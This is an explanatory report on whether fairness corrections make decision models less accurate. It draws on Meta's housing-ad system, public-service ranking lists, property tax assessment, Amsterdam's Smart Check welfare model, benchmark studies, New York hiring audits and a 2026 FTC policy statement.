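The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated its makeup by averaging the audiences of all the ads that ran with VRS. This makes the system look better, because any set of results tends to lie near its own average. Still, ads for products as different as golf and hair care all ended up within 10 points of the same racial mix, which would be unlikely if VRS had no effect.

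With VRS on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. To change an ad's audience, VRS has to win auctions it would otherwise lose or give up some it would have won cheaply, and the advertiser pays for this out of a fixed budget. The hair-product ad normally went mostly to Black users and women. In four of its six pairs, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups compared. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, because it narrows a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

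The campaigns were small, and none advertised housing. The two ads in each pair also went to separate audiences so they wouldn't bid against each other, and may therefore have faced different competition. The 12% figure is good evidence that VRS can raise costs, but it is an uncertain estimate of what landlords paid.

Some of the cost seems avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. These nearly always reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign under VRS. They warn that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, so the two methods may not be equally fair. Housing advertisers could not easily copy the method, because Meta sets the gender selection for such ads to "all", according to its developer guide, *Ads and Commerce*. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using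 the race estimates it already makes for VRS.

### What a compliant system could still do

The targets are based on impressions rather than the number of people who see an ad. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the impressions would be evenly split, even though 100 men and only one woman had seen it.

They also count every ad equally, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political ads from 2024, assuming that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore have met its 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that it did, and Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence against it: ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10% limit for race slightly more often (85.5%) than all ads with at least 300. But the larger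 category doesn't separate ads with 2,000 impressions from ads with 2 million.

The complaint listed seven protected traits, including disability, religion and national origin, but the targets cover only race and sex. VRS also does not address discrimination against combinations of traits, according to *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and regulators based on the same research. For example, an ad could reach the right share of women and the right share of Black users but very few Black women. The targets also don't measure the correction's downsides or whether anyone found a home through an ad they would otherwise have missed.

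### After the settlement expired

When the Justice Department agreed the targets, it announced that court oversight would run through 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept VRS running since. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), a page for publishing results, dates from January 2025, and the last reviewer's report listed in the department's case summary covers May to August 2024. Neither page documents the settlement's final 22 months.

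Meta did not immediately drop its special rules for housing ads. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, compared versions of Meta's page on these rules from 28 June and 1 August and found that Meta had edited two of the page's 39 sentences and added or removed none. But the housing label also restricts whom advertisers can target, so Meta could have kept it without still adjusting the bids.

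Meta extended VRS to employment and credit ads voluntarily, so those ads are a better clue to what it does without a court order. When Imana and colleagues labelled their hair-product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% it got with no label.

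## Public services: outreach lists, property tax and welfare checks

Public agencies also work from ranked lists. A county with only enough staff to offer help to 500 people can use a model to rank residents by how likely they are to need it. The agency can often find out later who needed help, because it records who went to jail or dropped out of school. Researchers can use those records to measure how much accuracy an agency would lose by treating groups more equally.

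### Four lists of fixed length

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, did this in four settings.

| Setting | Places on the list | Outcome predicted | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | Jail booking within a year | 12% | White people and others |
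| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 500 properties | Housing violation | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School dropout, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Not returning next year | 25% | Students unusually old for their grade and others |
| School crowdfunding, DonorsChoose | 1,000 requests | Not fully funded within four months | 24% | High-poverty schools and others |

The researchers worked with the agencies on the first three projects. DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask the public to pay for classroom supplies, did not take part, so the researchers used data it had released in 2014 and imagined a programme that helped requests at risk of failing.

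All four programmes offer help or protection, so the main harm is missing someone who needs it. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore measured fairness by the true positive rate, which in Johnson County is the share of people heading for jail who are on the list. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of people on the list who have the predicted outcome.

They equalised the true positive rates with a separate cutoff for each group, which doesn't change the scores and so adds no statistical bias. To find the cutoffs, they took a past cohort whose outcomes they knew and ranked each group by score. They worked down both rankings, keeping the true positive rates equal, until the list was full. The number of people selected from each group, such as 360 and 140, became that group's number of places. They then retrained the model on newer data and filled those places from the next cohort, whose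 outcomes they had not used to set the numbers. They repeated this process on five to ten cohorts in each setting.

Before the adjustment, the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others in Johnson County, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. Separate cutoffs narrowed these gaps substantially on the later cohorts, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

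None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but with only five to ten cohorts, a test could easily miss a small loss. If the scores are accurate, a single cutoff gives the highest expected precision, so the adjustment likely caused some loss. The size of the measured change is better evidence than the significance test. A change of one percentage point is 5 people on a list of 500, or 100 students on a list of 10,000.

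In an initial test in Johnson County, every candidate model had a significant racial gap, so choosing a fairer model, as lenders do, would not have been enough. Combining the best model for each group did not help either. Hispanic people made up only about 11% of each cohort, and a model that performed best on so few people often did worse on the next cohort.

### Why swapping people near the cutoff costs little

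Suppose a county has 500 places on an outreach list and two groups, A and B. Over the next year, 1,200 people in A and 400 in B will go to jail. With a single cutoff at 40% risk, the list has 410 people from A and 90 from B. The county then moves 50 places from A to B.

| | One cutoff, 40% | Cutoffs of 44% for A and 36% for B |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list, A and B | 410 and 90 | 360 and 140 |
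| Of these, people who will go to jail | 201 and 41 | 180 and 60 |
| True positive rate | 17% and 10% | 15% and 15% |
| Precision | 48.4% | 48.0% |

The 50 people who lose their places have risks between 40% and 44%, averaging 42%. The 50 who replace them have risks between 36% and 40%, averaging 38%. The county therefore expects to reach 21 fewer people in A who will go to jail and 19 more in B. The swap closes a large gap while reaching only two fewer such people overall, because everyone swapped was close to the cutoff.

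The number of people missed grows faster than the number of swaps. Suppose the county had to move 100 places, twice as many as before, and risks were spread just as evenly further from the cutoff. Those losing places would have an average risk of 44%, and those gaining them 36%. The county would then reach eight fewer people, four times the earlier loss.

Equalising the rates can lower precision much more when the model predicts poorly for one group. If the model cannot tell the remaining people in B apart and gives them all a 15% risk, few of the new places for B go to people who will go to jail. The county therefore has to move about 88 places to equalise the rates. Overall, it reaches 25 fewer people who will go to jail, and precision falls by five points.

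Rodolfa and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results but did not test it. They also expect the adjustment to reduce precision more on longer lists, where people near the cutoff have lower risks and each change in the true positive rate takes more swaps. When they varied the length of the Johnson County list, precision with and without the adjustment stayed almost identical, so they did not find the length at which the loss becomes noticeable.

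The Broward estimate amounts to a loss of only about 1.3 percentage points of precision, or four more violent arrests for every 300 people detained, although its 7% rise in violent crime sounds far worse.

These results come from replaying past data. San Jose tested its model's accuracy in a four-month field trial, but the fairness comparison used historical records. Jail bookings depend on whom the police arrest, so the Johnson County records may contain label bias. A county that used race to set its cutoffs would face the same legal objection as a court that did so.

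### Why cheaper homes pay too much property tax

Making the agencies' lists fairer makes them slightly less accurate. In US property tax, fairness has a different meaning, and it usually improves along with accuracy. A local assessor estimates what each home would sell for, and the owner pays a percentage of that estimate, less any exemptions. The tax is meant to be proportional, so the owner of a $300,000 home should pay three times as much as the owner of a $100,000 home.

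*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) compared property tax assessments with sale prices in 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties. By one common measure, assessments in 98% of counties were regressive, meaning that owners of cheaper homes paid tax on a larger share of their home's value. That measure tends to exaggerate the problem, but other measures also show that counties with more accurate assessments tend to have fairer ones.

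Corruption and legal limits on assessments explain some of this, but the main causes are poor data and simple models. A buyer can see a rotten floor or a new kitchen, but the assessor often has only basic records such as the house's size and age, so assessments tend towards the local average.

A hypothetical county has two neighbourhoods of equal size. In the cheaper one, half the homes sell for $100,000 and half for $200,000, depending on their condition. In the more expensive one, half sell for $200,000 and half for $300,000. The table compares three ways to assess the homes.

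| Sale price | Neighbourhood known | Assessments pushed apart | Condition also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $200,000, cheaper neighbourhood | $150,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $200,000, dearer neighbourhood | $250,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| $300,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Price-related differential | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Root-mean-square error | $50,000 | $71,000 | $0 |

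The price-related differential is the average ratio of assessment to price, divided by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. A result above 1.03 counts as regressive. An assessor who knows only which of two neighbourhoods each home is in fails this test, even though the assessments are right on average in both neighbourhoods. The owner of a $100,000 home pays tax on $150,000, while the owner of a $300,000 home pays tax on $250,000.

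The assessor could pass the test without new data by moving the two neighbourhoods' assessments further apart, as in the middle column. But this adds statistical bias, because assessments are then $50,000 too low on average in the cheaper neighbourhood and $50,000 too high in the more expensive one. Learning each home's condition removes both the regressivity and the error.

Perfectly accurate assessments would also make the property tax proportional, so accuracy and fairness have the same ideal here. This is not the case when fairness means equal selection rates, which perfect accuracy would not produce if base rates differ.

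### More data, and almost no trade-offs

Although perfectly accurate assessments would also be fair, a gain in accuracy can make the property tax less fair. Owners of expensive homes appeal their assessments more often than other owners. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the top fifth by price appealed at four times the rate of those in the bottom fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but they mostly lower the tax on expensive homes, so they can make assessments both more accurate and more regressive.

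Smith and colleagues prove a formula for when this happens. Suppose models 1 and 2 predict the logarithm of price and have the same average prediction. Measure fairness by the covariance between predictions and actual prices, which is low when a model pulls everything towards the average. Then

change in fairness = ½ × [(Var₂ − Var₁) + (MSE₁ − MSE₂)]

where Var is the variance of a model's predictions and MSE is its mean squared error. A model with a smaller error is therefore also fairer unless its predictions bunch together by more than the error falls. New data about homes usually spreads the predictions out, which helps on both counts.

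The researchers simulated assessments in 2,059 counties to see how often the two goals conflict in practice. For each county they built one model with three facts about each home, such as its size and age, and another with every fact available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly between the two models in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. The one exception may be due to chance, given how many counties they tested.

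Beating a model that uses only three facts is easy, so they also tried to improve on counties' existing assessments. In 1,619 counties without legal caps on how fast assessments can rise, they compared predictions based on the current assessment and date of sale with predictions that also used neighbourhood census data, excluding race. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and the other nine had a trade-off.

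The trade-off was rare where the census data made a clear difference, but in most counties the data did not significantly change both measures. The experiments also tested only the effect of adding information. They did not test what a county would lose by keeping its existing data and forcing its assessments to be proportional, the step that added bias in the example. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs may be more common where assessments are already close to the best possible.

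Cook County has used a more flexible model since 2019, and Smith and colleagues report that tax obligations have since fallen by more than a billion dollars for owners in the bottom 70% of the price range.

Sale prices can themselves be unfair. Smith and colleagues cite research finding that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were valued up to 23% lower than comparable homes elsewhere. An assessment that matches a depressed price doesn't restore the owner's lost wealth, but it keeps the county from taxing them on more than the home would sell for. In the simulations, using census data lowered the average assessment in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

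### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, a job that caseworkers did by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors. Unlike property tax assessors, it had no sale prices to check its model against.

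Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, audited Smart Check with the city's help. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not their sex, age or nationality. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

The city judged fairness by the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number of people in the group. The false positive rate instead divides by only the number who did not need investigating. The table gives Lighthouse's figures for the original model, with base rates calculated from them.

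| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (applications judged to need investigation) | 60% | 47% |
| Share flagged | 53% | 35% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 26% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 33% | 40% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

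But when the model flagged a Dutch person, it was more likely to be wrong. The same conflict arose in Broward County, also because recorded base rates differed between groups. Lighthouse received only totals for each group, which are not enough to check whether the scores were calibrated.

The recorded difference may not have been real. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective, and it had trained the model only on people whom staff had chosen to investigate. In its own tests, caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Suppose 10 applicants in each group need investigating. Caseworkers flag 16 Dutch people and 12 non-Dutch people, and find eight real cases in each group. In the records, half of the flagged Dutch applicants and two thirds of the flagged non-Dutch applicants are real cases, although the groups are identical. A model trained on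 those records would learn that non-Dutch applicants are riskier. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but it would explain why the model and the caseworkers erred in opposite directions.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to fix the gap by reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Kamiran and Calders described the method in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012). It leaves every label as it is and gives each case a weight based on its group and label. The formula, as set out in the software documentation of Holistic AI, is:

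weight = expected share of cases / observed share of cases

The expected share is the share a combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated. Suppose half of 1,000 past investigations found a problem.

| | Cases | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, problem found | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |
| Western, problem found | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
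| Western, no problem | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |

In the real records, problems appear in 60% of non-Western cases and 43% of Western ones. Weighting changes both rates to 50%. If the difference is real and the model can infer nationality from its other inputs, its scores will be about 10 points too low for non-Western applicants and 7 points too high for Western ones. If caseworkers' choices or mistakes produced the difference, the weights correct an error.

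*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), which uses simulated data, argues that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the outcome is more common, but that it may correct a harm when the records undercount a group's true cases.

Amsterdam changed the weights in the directions shown in the table. When the city tested the new model on applications from 2021 and 2022, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. But the correction also substantially increased the difference between the two groups in how often flags were wrong, as expected from the Broward arithmetic. It also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked for.

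### The live pilot

Amsterdam then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse. Staff still checked each flagged application before a full investigation, and an employee made the final decision.

The errors now fell on different people. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

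Too low a threshold probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. If about 7% of new applications deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 would greatly overstate the chance that an application was one of them. In an evenly split training set, that score means odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. Multiplying those odds by the real-world odds of 0.07/0.93 gives 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. This unintended error would be several times larger than any bias from the weights in the example, and it would affect every group. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have fixed it by raising the threshold.

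Reweighting alone cannot explain the reversal between groups, because the same reweighted model had shown little difference by nationality in the earlier test, and the city had not reweighted by sex. Something else must have differed in the pilot, such as the mix of applicants or how staff judged their cases. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) explains how a model that is fair on its training data can become unfair when the relationship between group and outcome changes.

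Chance may also have played a part. If there were 1,600 applicants, half of them women, and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of them, a 22% gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The same percentage gap would be less likely to arise by chance if there were more wrong flags.

The audit has its own weaknesses. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

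### Why the city stopped

The project's managers wanted about another year to improve the model. But they could not rule out that it discriminated, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

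In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates called on the city to drop the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that a fairer model would not have addressed.

Welfare checks were still unfair after Amsterdam stopped the pilot. The city went back to using caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to its own analysis. It promised a report on human bias in the process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

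## Counts across benchmark datasets and published audits

To count how often fairness corrections make models less accurate, researchers need more cases than the one pilot in Amsterdam, so they use public datasets in which the outcomes are already known. They train an ordinary model, apply a fairness method, and record whether accuracy fell and whether the gap between groups narrowed.

### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

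Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods on five datasets: US census income records (Adult), the Broward County records, German credit records, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and a US survey of medical care. They compared groups by sex, race or age, which gave eight tasks, and used seven kinds of model. They repeated each of the 938 workable combinations 50 times with different random splits of the data.

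| Result after applying a method | Share |
|---|---|
| Accuracy fell | 66% of combinations |
| Performance fell, average of 11 measures | 53% of combinations |
| Gap in selection rates narrowed | 59% of combinations |
| Gap in true positive rates narrowed | 52% of combinations |
| Gap in overall error rates narrowed | 24% of combinations |
| Fairness improved, average of four measures | 46% of combinations |
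| Performance and fairness both worsened | 25% of single runs |

Every row except the last counts only statistically significant changes. With 50 repetitions, even a very small loss can be significant, so the 66% shows how often accuracy fell but not by how much.

The last row counts every run in which performance and fairness both worsened, even slightly. A method with no effect would do this in about a quarter of runs by chance, if its random changes in performance and fairness were unrelated, so the differences between methods are more informative than the total. Reweighting, the method Amsterdam used, made both worse in 12% of runs. One version of the method that Pleiss and colleagues proposed, which preserves calibration by withholding information, did so in 68%.

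Some methods also did badly because they were designed for one measure of fairness and evaluated on another. One method that targets selection rates worsened both accuracy and the gap in selection rates in only 1.3% of runs. When Chen and colleagues instead measured the gap in true and false positive rates, it worsened both accuracy and that gap in 22.6% of runs.

They also compared each method with a deliberately crude baseline that replaces a random share of the model's predictions with the most common outcome. This narrows the gap between groups by treating more people alike, but it needlessly loses accuracy, so any sensible method should beat it. Reweighting beat it in 77% of runs, the highest share among the 17 methods. No method gave the best trade-off in more than 30% of the comparisons.

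### Comparing methods on equal terms

Counts like these can be misleading when the methods start with models of different quality, or when one method closes the gap completely and another only narrows it. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, by Cruz and Hardt, addresses both problems.

Suppose model A, trained without a fairness constraint, has 83% accuracy and a 30-point gap in error rates between groups. Model B, trained with one, has 80% accuracy and a 5-point gap. Neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt would first "unprocess" B, which means keeping its scores but choosing new thresholds for each group to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. If B then reaches only 81%, A has the better scores. They would next set group-specific thresholds on A's scores that allow the same 5-point gap as B. If A still has 81% accuracy, compared with B's original 80%, then B's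 fairness training had no advantage over adjusting A's thresholds.

The permitted gap, r, applies to both error rates and every pair of groups a and b:

|P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) − P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b)| ≤ r, for y = 0 and y = 1

Setting r to zero gives equalized odds, which can require lotteries for every group but one. In one of the paper's examples, allowing a gap of five points removed the need for any lottery.

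Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, trying 50 settings for each combination of model and fairness method. On each dataset, they picked the model with the most accurate scores after unprocessing, without considering fairness, and varied its thresholds. The resulting models matched or beat all the others at every permitted gap, within the margin of error.

These thresholds leave the scores unchanged, so getting the best available balance of accuracy and equal error rates in these tests did not require adding statistical bias to the scores. Accuracy still fell as the permitted gap in error rates shrank. US employers and lenders generally may not use separate thresholds by race or sex.

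On three of the five main census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. Some of these methods use far more computing time than ordinary training, which may explain part of their advantage.

### The larger comparisons of 2025 and 2026

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison. It used 44 datasets, which gave 136 combinations of dataset and protected trait. Seven fairness methods and an ordinary model were each run five times on every combination, for a total of 5,440 models. The methods often changed accuracy or fairness by 0.01 or less. Where the changes were larger, better fairness often came with worse predictions. The ranking of the methods varied greatly between datasets, and how well a method worked depended partly on how easily a model could infer people's group from their other data.

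Even these 44 datasets are less varied than they look, because 21 of them are versions of four sources: a US census survey, the Portuguese bank's records, the German credit records and the Broward records. Simson and colleagues describe their results as illustrative, not as a definitive benchmark.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied who gains and who loses when eight methods are applied to four kinds of model, using the same five datasets as the 2022 study. The table covers the 256 cases involving a single protected trait.

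| | Favoured group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate rose significantly | 7% | 64% |
| Selection rate fell significantly | 52% | 3% |
| True positive rate rose significantly | 7% | 55% |
| True positive rate fell significantly | 51% | 4% |

Earlier studies of image and language models had found levelling down, but here the methods mostly moved favourable decisions from one group to the other. The favoured group's selection rate fell modestly, by an average of 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the method.

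The researchers also applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group. This helped that group without hurting the other, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. But it works by approving more people in total, so it would not help a county with only 500 places on its outreach list.

The most recent of these comparisons, Narla's *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), tested only separate thresholds. Narla used a standard software package to equalise selection rates in eight evaluations. The thresholds narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where it was originally above 20 points. They widened it in three of the four combinations where it was already below five points.

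Most of the failures among the large gaps came from tiny groups. The package measures the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates, whatever their size, and the Broward test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the thresholds narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The last failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on data the model had not been trained on. Five of the 14 cases used the same law school records, so they are not independent.

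Other recent tests do not give a general rate. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its new method beat a trade-off baseline in 79.9% of cases across ten benchmark tasks. The method changes the training data by recording some members of the favoured group who have good outcomes as members of the other group. Like reweighting, this can add statistical bias if the groups' outcomes really differ. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) finds that conventional methods consistently outperform those based on language models on tabular data. For images, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) finds that ordinary training often does as well as specialised fairness methods. Training on randomly altered copies of the images improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets.

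### Why these shares do not describe working systems

Researchers reuse these datasets because they are public and familiar, so the results do not come from a random sample of the models that organisations use. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 90% of fairness papers use three datasets or fewer. Using many tasks does not solve the problem. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses 120, but they all come from a single year of one US census survey.

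*BiMi Sheets* (2025) warns that three of the most popular datasets, Adult, the Broward records and the German credit records, are not appropriate for testing fairness methods, yet six of the eight tasks in the 2022 study came from them. One of those tasks was to reduce bias between the sexes in the German records, which cover 1,000 people from the 1970s. Cruz and Hardt left these records out partly because coding problems make it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately.

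In the Adult dataset, the model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000, using census data from 1994. Ding and colleagues criticised this cutoff as arbitrary in 2021 and built new census datasets to replace Adult. The cutoff matters because only 31% of men and 11% of women in the data are above it. A model that predicts a low income for everybody is right 75% of the time and has equal selection rates, so a model with 85% accuracy could equalise its selection rates by losing no more than 10 points of accuracy. If the cutoff were the median income, predicting a low income for everybody would be right only half the time, and equal selection rates might appear to require a much larger loss of accuracy.

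The counts don't account for faults in the labels. The medical survey records how much care people used, but researchers treat this as how much care people needed, which is the same mistake behind the hospital's cost score. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that fairness constraints on COMPAS need not make it less accurate about what courts want to know, because the tool relies on imprecise variables.

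The ordinary models were often not well tuned. In 2022, Chen and colleagues ran their three traditional models on the software's default settings, and Narla did the same with all the models in the 2026 study. A fairness method can then seem to improve accuracy because it uses a better model. Simson and colleagues compared every fairness method with a simple logistic regression, even those that train a different kind of model, so some of the changes they measured come from switching models.

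A change in the decision rule can distort the results just as badly. In Narla's test on consumer loans, the ordinary model used the standard cutoff, while the corrected one used cutoffs that weighted accuracy equally for defaulters and non-defaulters. The corrected model predicted default at nearly equal rates across income groups, but the rate was about 40%, up from under 4% in the ordinary model, and only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Most of the increase probably came from the new cutoffs and not from the fairness rule, but Narla did not run the test that would separate their effects.

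Many tests also use a stricter standard of equality than organisations do. Researchers usually set group-specific thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, whereas the four-fifths rule for US employers allows a gap. The size of the gap also depends on how many groups are compared. In the census income data, Cruz and Hardt found that the most accurate model had a 38-point gap in error rates across four racial groups, but a 16-point gap when they compared only Black and white people.

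Above all, these studies measure accuracy and gaps in decisions between groups, not how often a method pushed a group's average score away from the group's true average. Even a perfect count of accuracy losses would therefore not show how often statistical bias occurred.

Rodolfa and colleagues found little trade-off in public services, as did Smith and colleagues, but researchers chose those settings too, so these results don't show how common the trade-off is in general either.

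### What New York's hiring audits publish

Audits of working systems could in principle fill the gap, and New York City requires some. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website.

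The summary gives the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It also gives each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool produces a score instead of a decision, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

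The law does not require employers to report how well the tool predicts job performance, whether the vendor corrected it for fairness, or what the results were before any correction.

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Tool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published: men selected | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Published: women selected | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Published: impact ratio for women | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Unpublished: correction | None | Better inputs | Points added to women's scores |
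| Unpublished: ratio before correction | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Unpublished: good performers among those selected, before and after | 70% | 65% and 70% | 75% and 70% |

The vendor of Tool 2 made it more accurate, while the vendor of Tool 3 made it less accurate to make its results more equal, probably in breach of the 1991 ban. The audits don't give readers enough information to distinguish the two changes.

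The median rule can also hide a gap. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0, but an employer that considers only the top 5% might still interview very few women.

The published audits are not a representative sample of all hiring tools. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers initially decide whether theirs qualify. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may think the law doesn't apply, or may be breaking it.

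### No count of deployed corrections

None of these sources gives the share of deployed models corrected for fairness, or the share of corrections that made scores statistically biased. The closest surveys are *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), which reviews 341 publications about fairness methods, and *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025), which sorts open-source tools by type and by whether their developers still maintain them, though a maintained tool may have few users. Interviews with lenders describe what some firms do, but not how common it is.

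In 2022, Chen and colleagues wanted to test their 17 methods on working software but could not, because organisations rarely release the code or data behind sensitive decisions. The researchers attribute this to privacy and legal concerns. For example, if a lender published proof that it had rejected a fairer alternative, someone could use that proof to sue it.

To produce a real rate, researchers would first need a list of the models in use in some field, such as every credit model at regulated US lenders. They could then draw a random sample. About 385 models would be enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. For each one they would need:

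- a record of any fairness correction, and whether it changed the target, data, model, scores, thresholds or final list;
- the scores and decisions from before and after the correction, for the same people;
- those people's later outcomes by group, including outcomes for some people the model would have turned down;
- an independent check on the recorded outcome, where one exists.

With these, researchers could calculate each group's average error before and after the correction, check calibration, and count how often the correction added bias.

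To find out how often bias was *needed*, researchers would also have to search for an unbiased model, or a better source of data, that closed the gap equally well. They would have to include organisations that considered a correction and rejected it, since the most expensive corrections may never reach deployment.

Anyone estimating how often making a model fairer makes it statistically biased would also have to decide whether to count models or people. A hospital score used on millions of patients and a small lender's model each count once in a tally of models, but a correction to the hospital score affects far more people.

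## The Federal Trade Commission's claim that bias safeguards suppress accuracy

Nobody has counted how often fairness corrections make working models less accurate, but the US government has begun making policy on the assumption that they do. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks to replace differing state AI rules with a light national policy. The order singled out a Colorado law against AI discrimination and warned that it could "force AI models to produce false results", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

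### The Commission's argument

The order gave the Commission 90 days, but it took more than six months. It published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, meaning those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decisions. The FTC argues that AI companies sell their systems as tools that try to give the best answer they can, so users expect an attempt at accuracy. On this view, a company misleads users if it secretly trains its system to pursue another goal. Steptoe, another law firm, quotes the statement's example of a company that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question.

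Under the statement, ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the statement also accepts that users may ask for inaccurate output, as in creative work. A company can avoid a charge of deception by telling users, prominently and repeatedly, that its system puts some other goal ahead of what they asked for. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. A company that secretly steers its system cannot defend itself by saying a state law required it.

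It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final version. Public comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the Federal Register entry described only a proposal.

The Commission judges accuracy by what users ask for or would reasonably expect, and some of the corrections in earlier sections would fail that test. The US Employment Service's adjusted test scores, which Congress banned in 1991, come closest to the conduct the Commission describes, because agencies did not show employers or applicants the size of the adjustment. The correction to the hospital score that predicted cost would pass, because hospitals wanted to find patients who needed extra care and changing the target brought the score closer to that goal.

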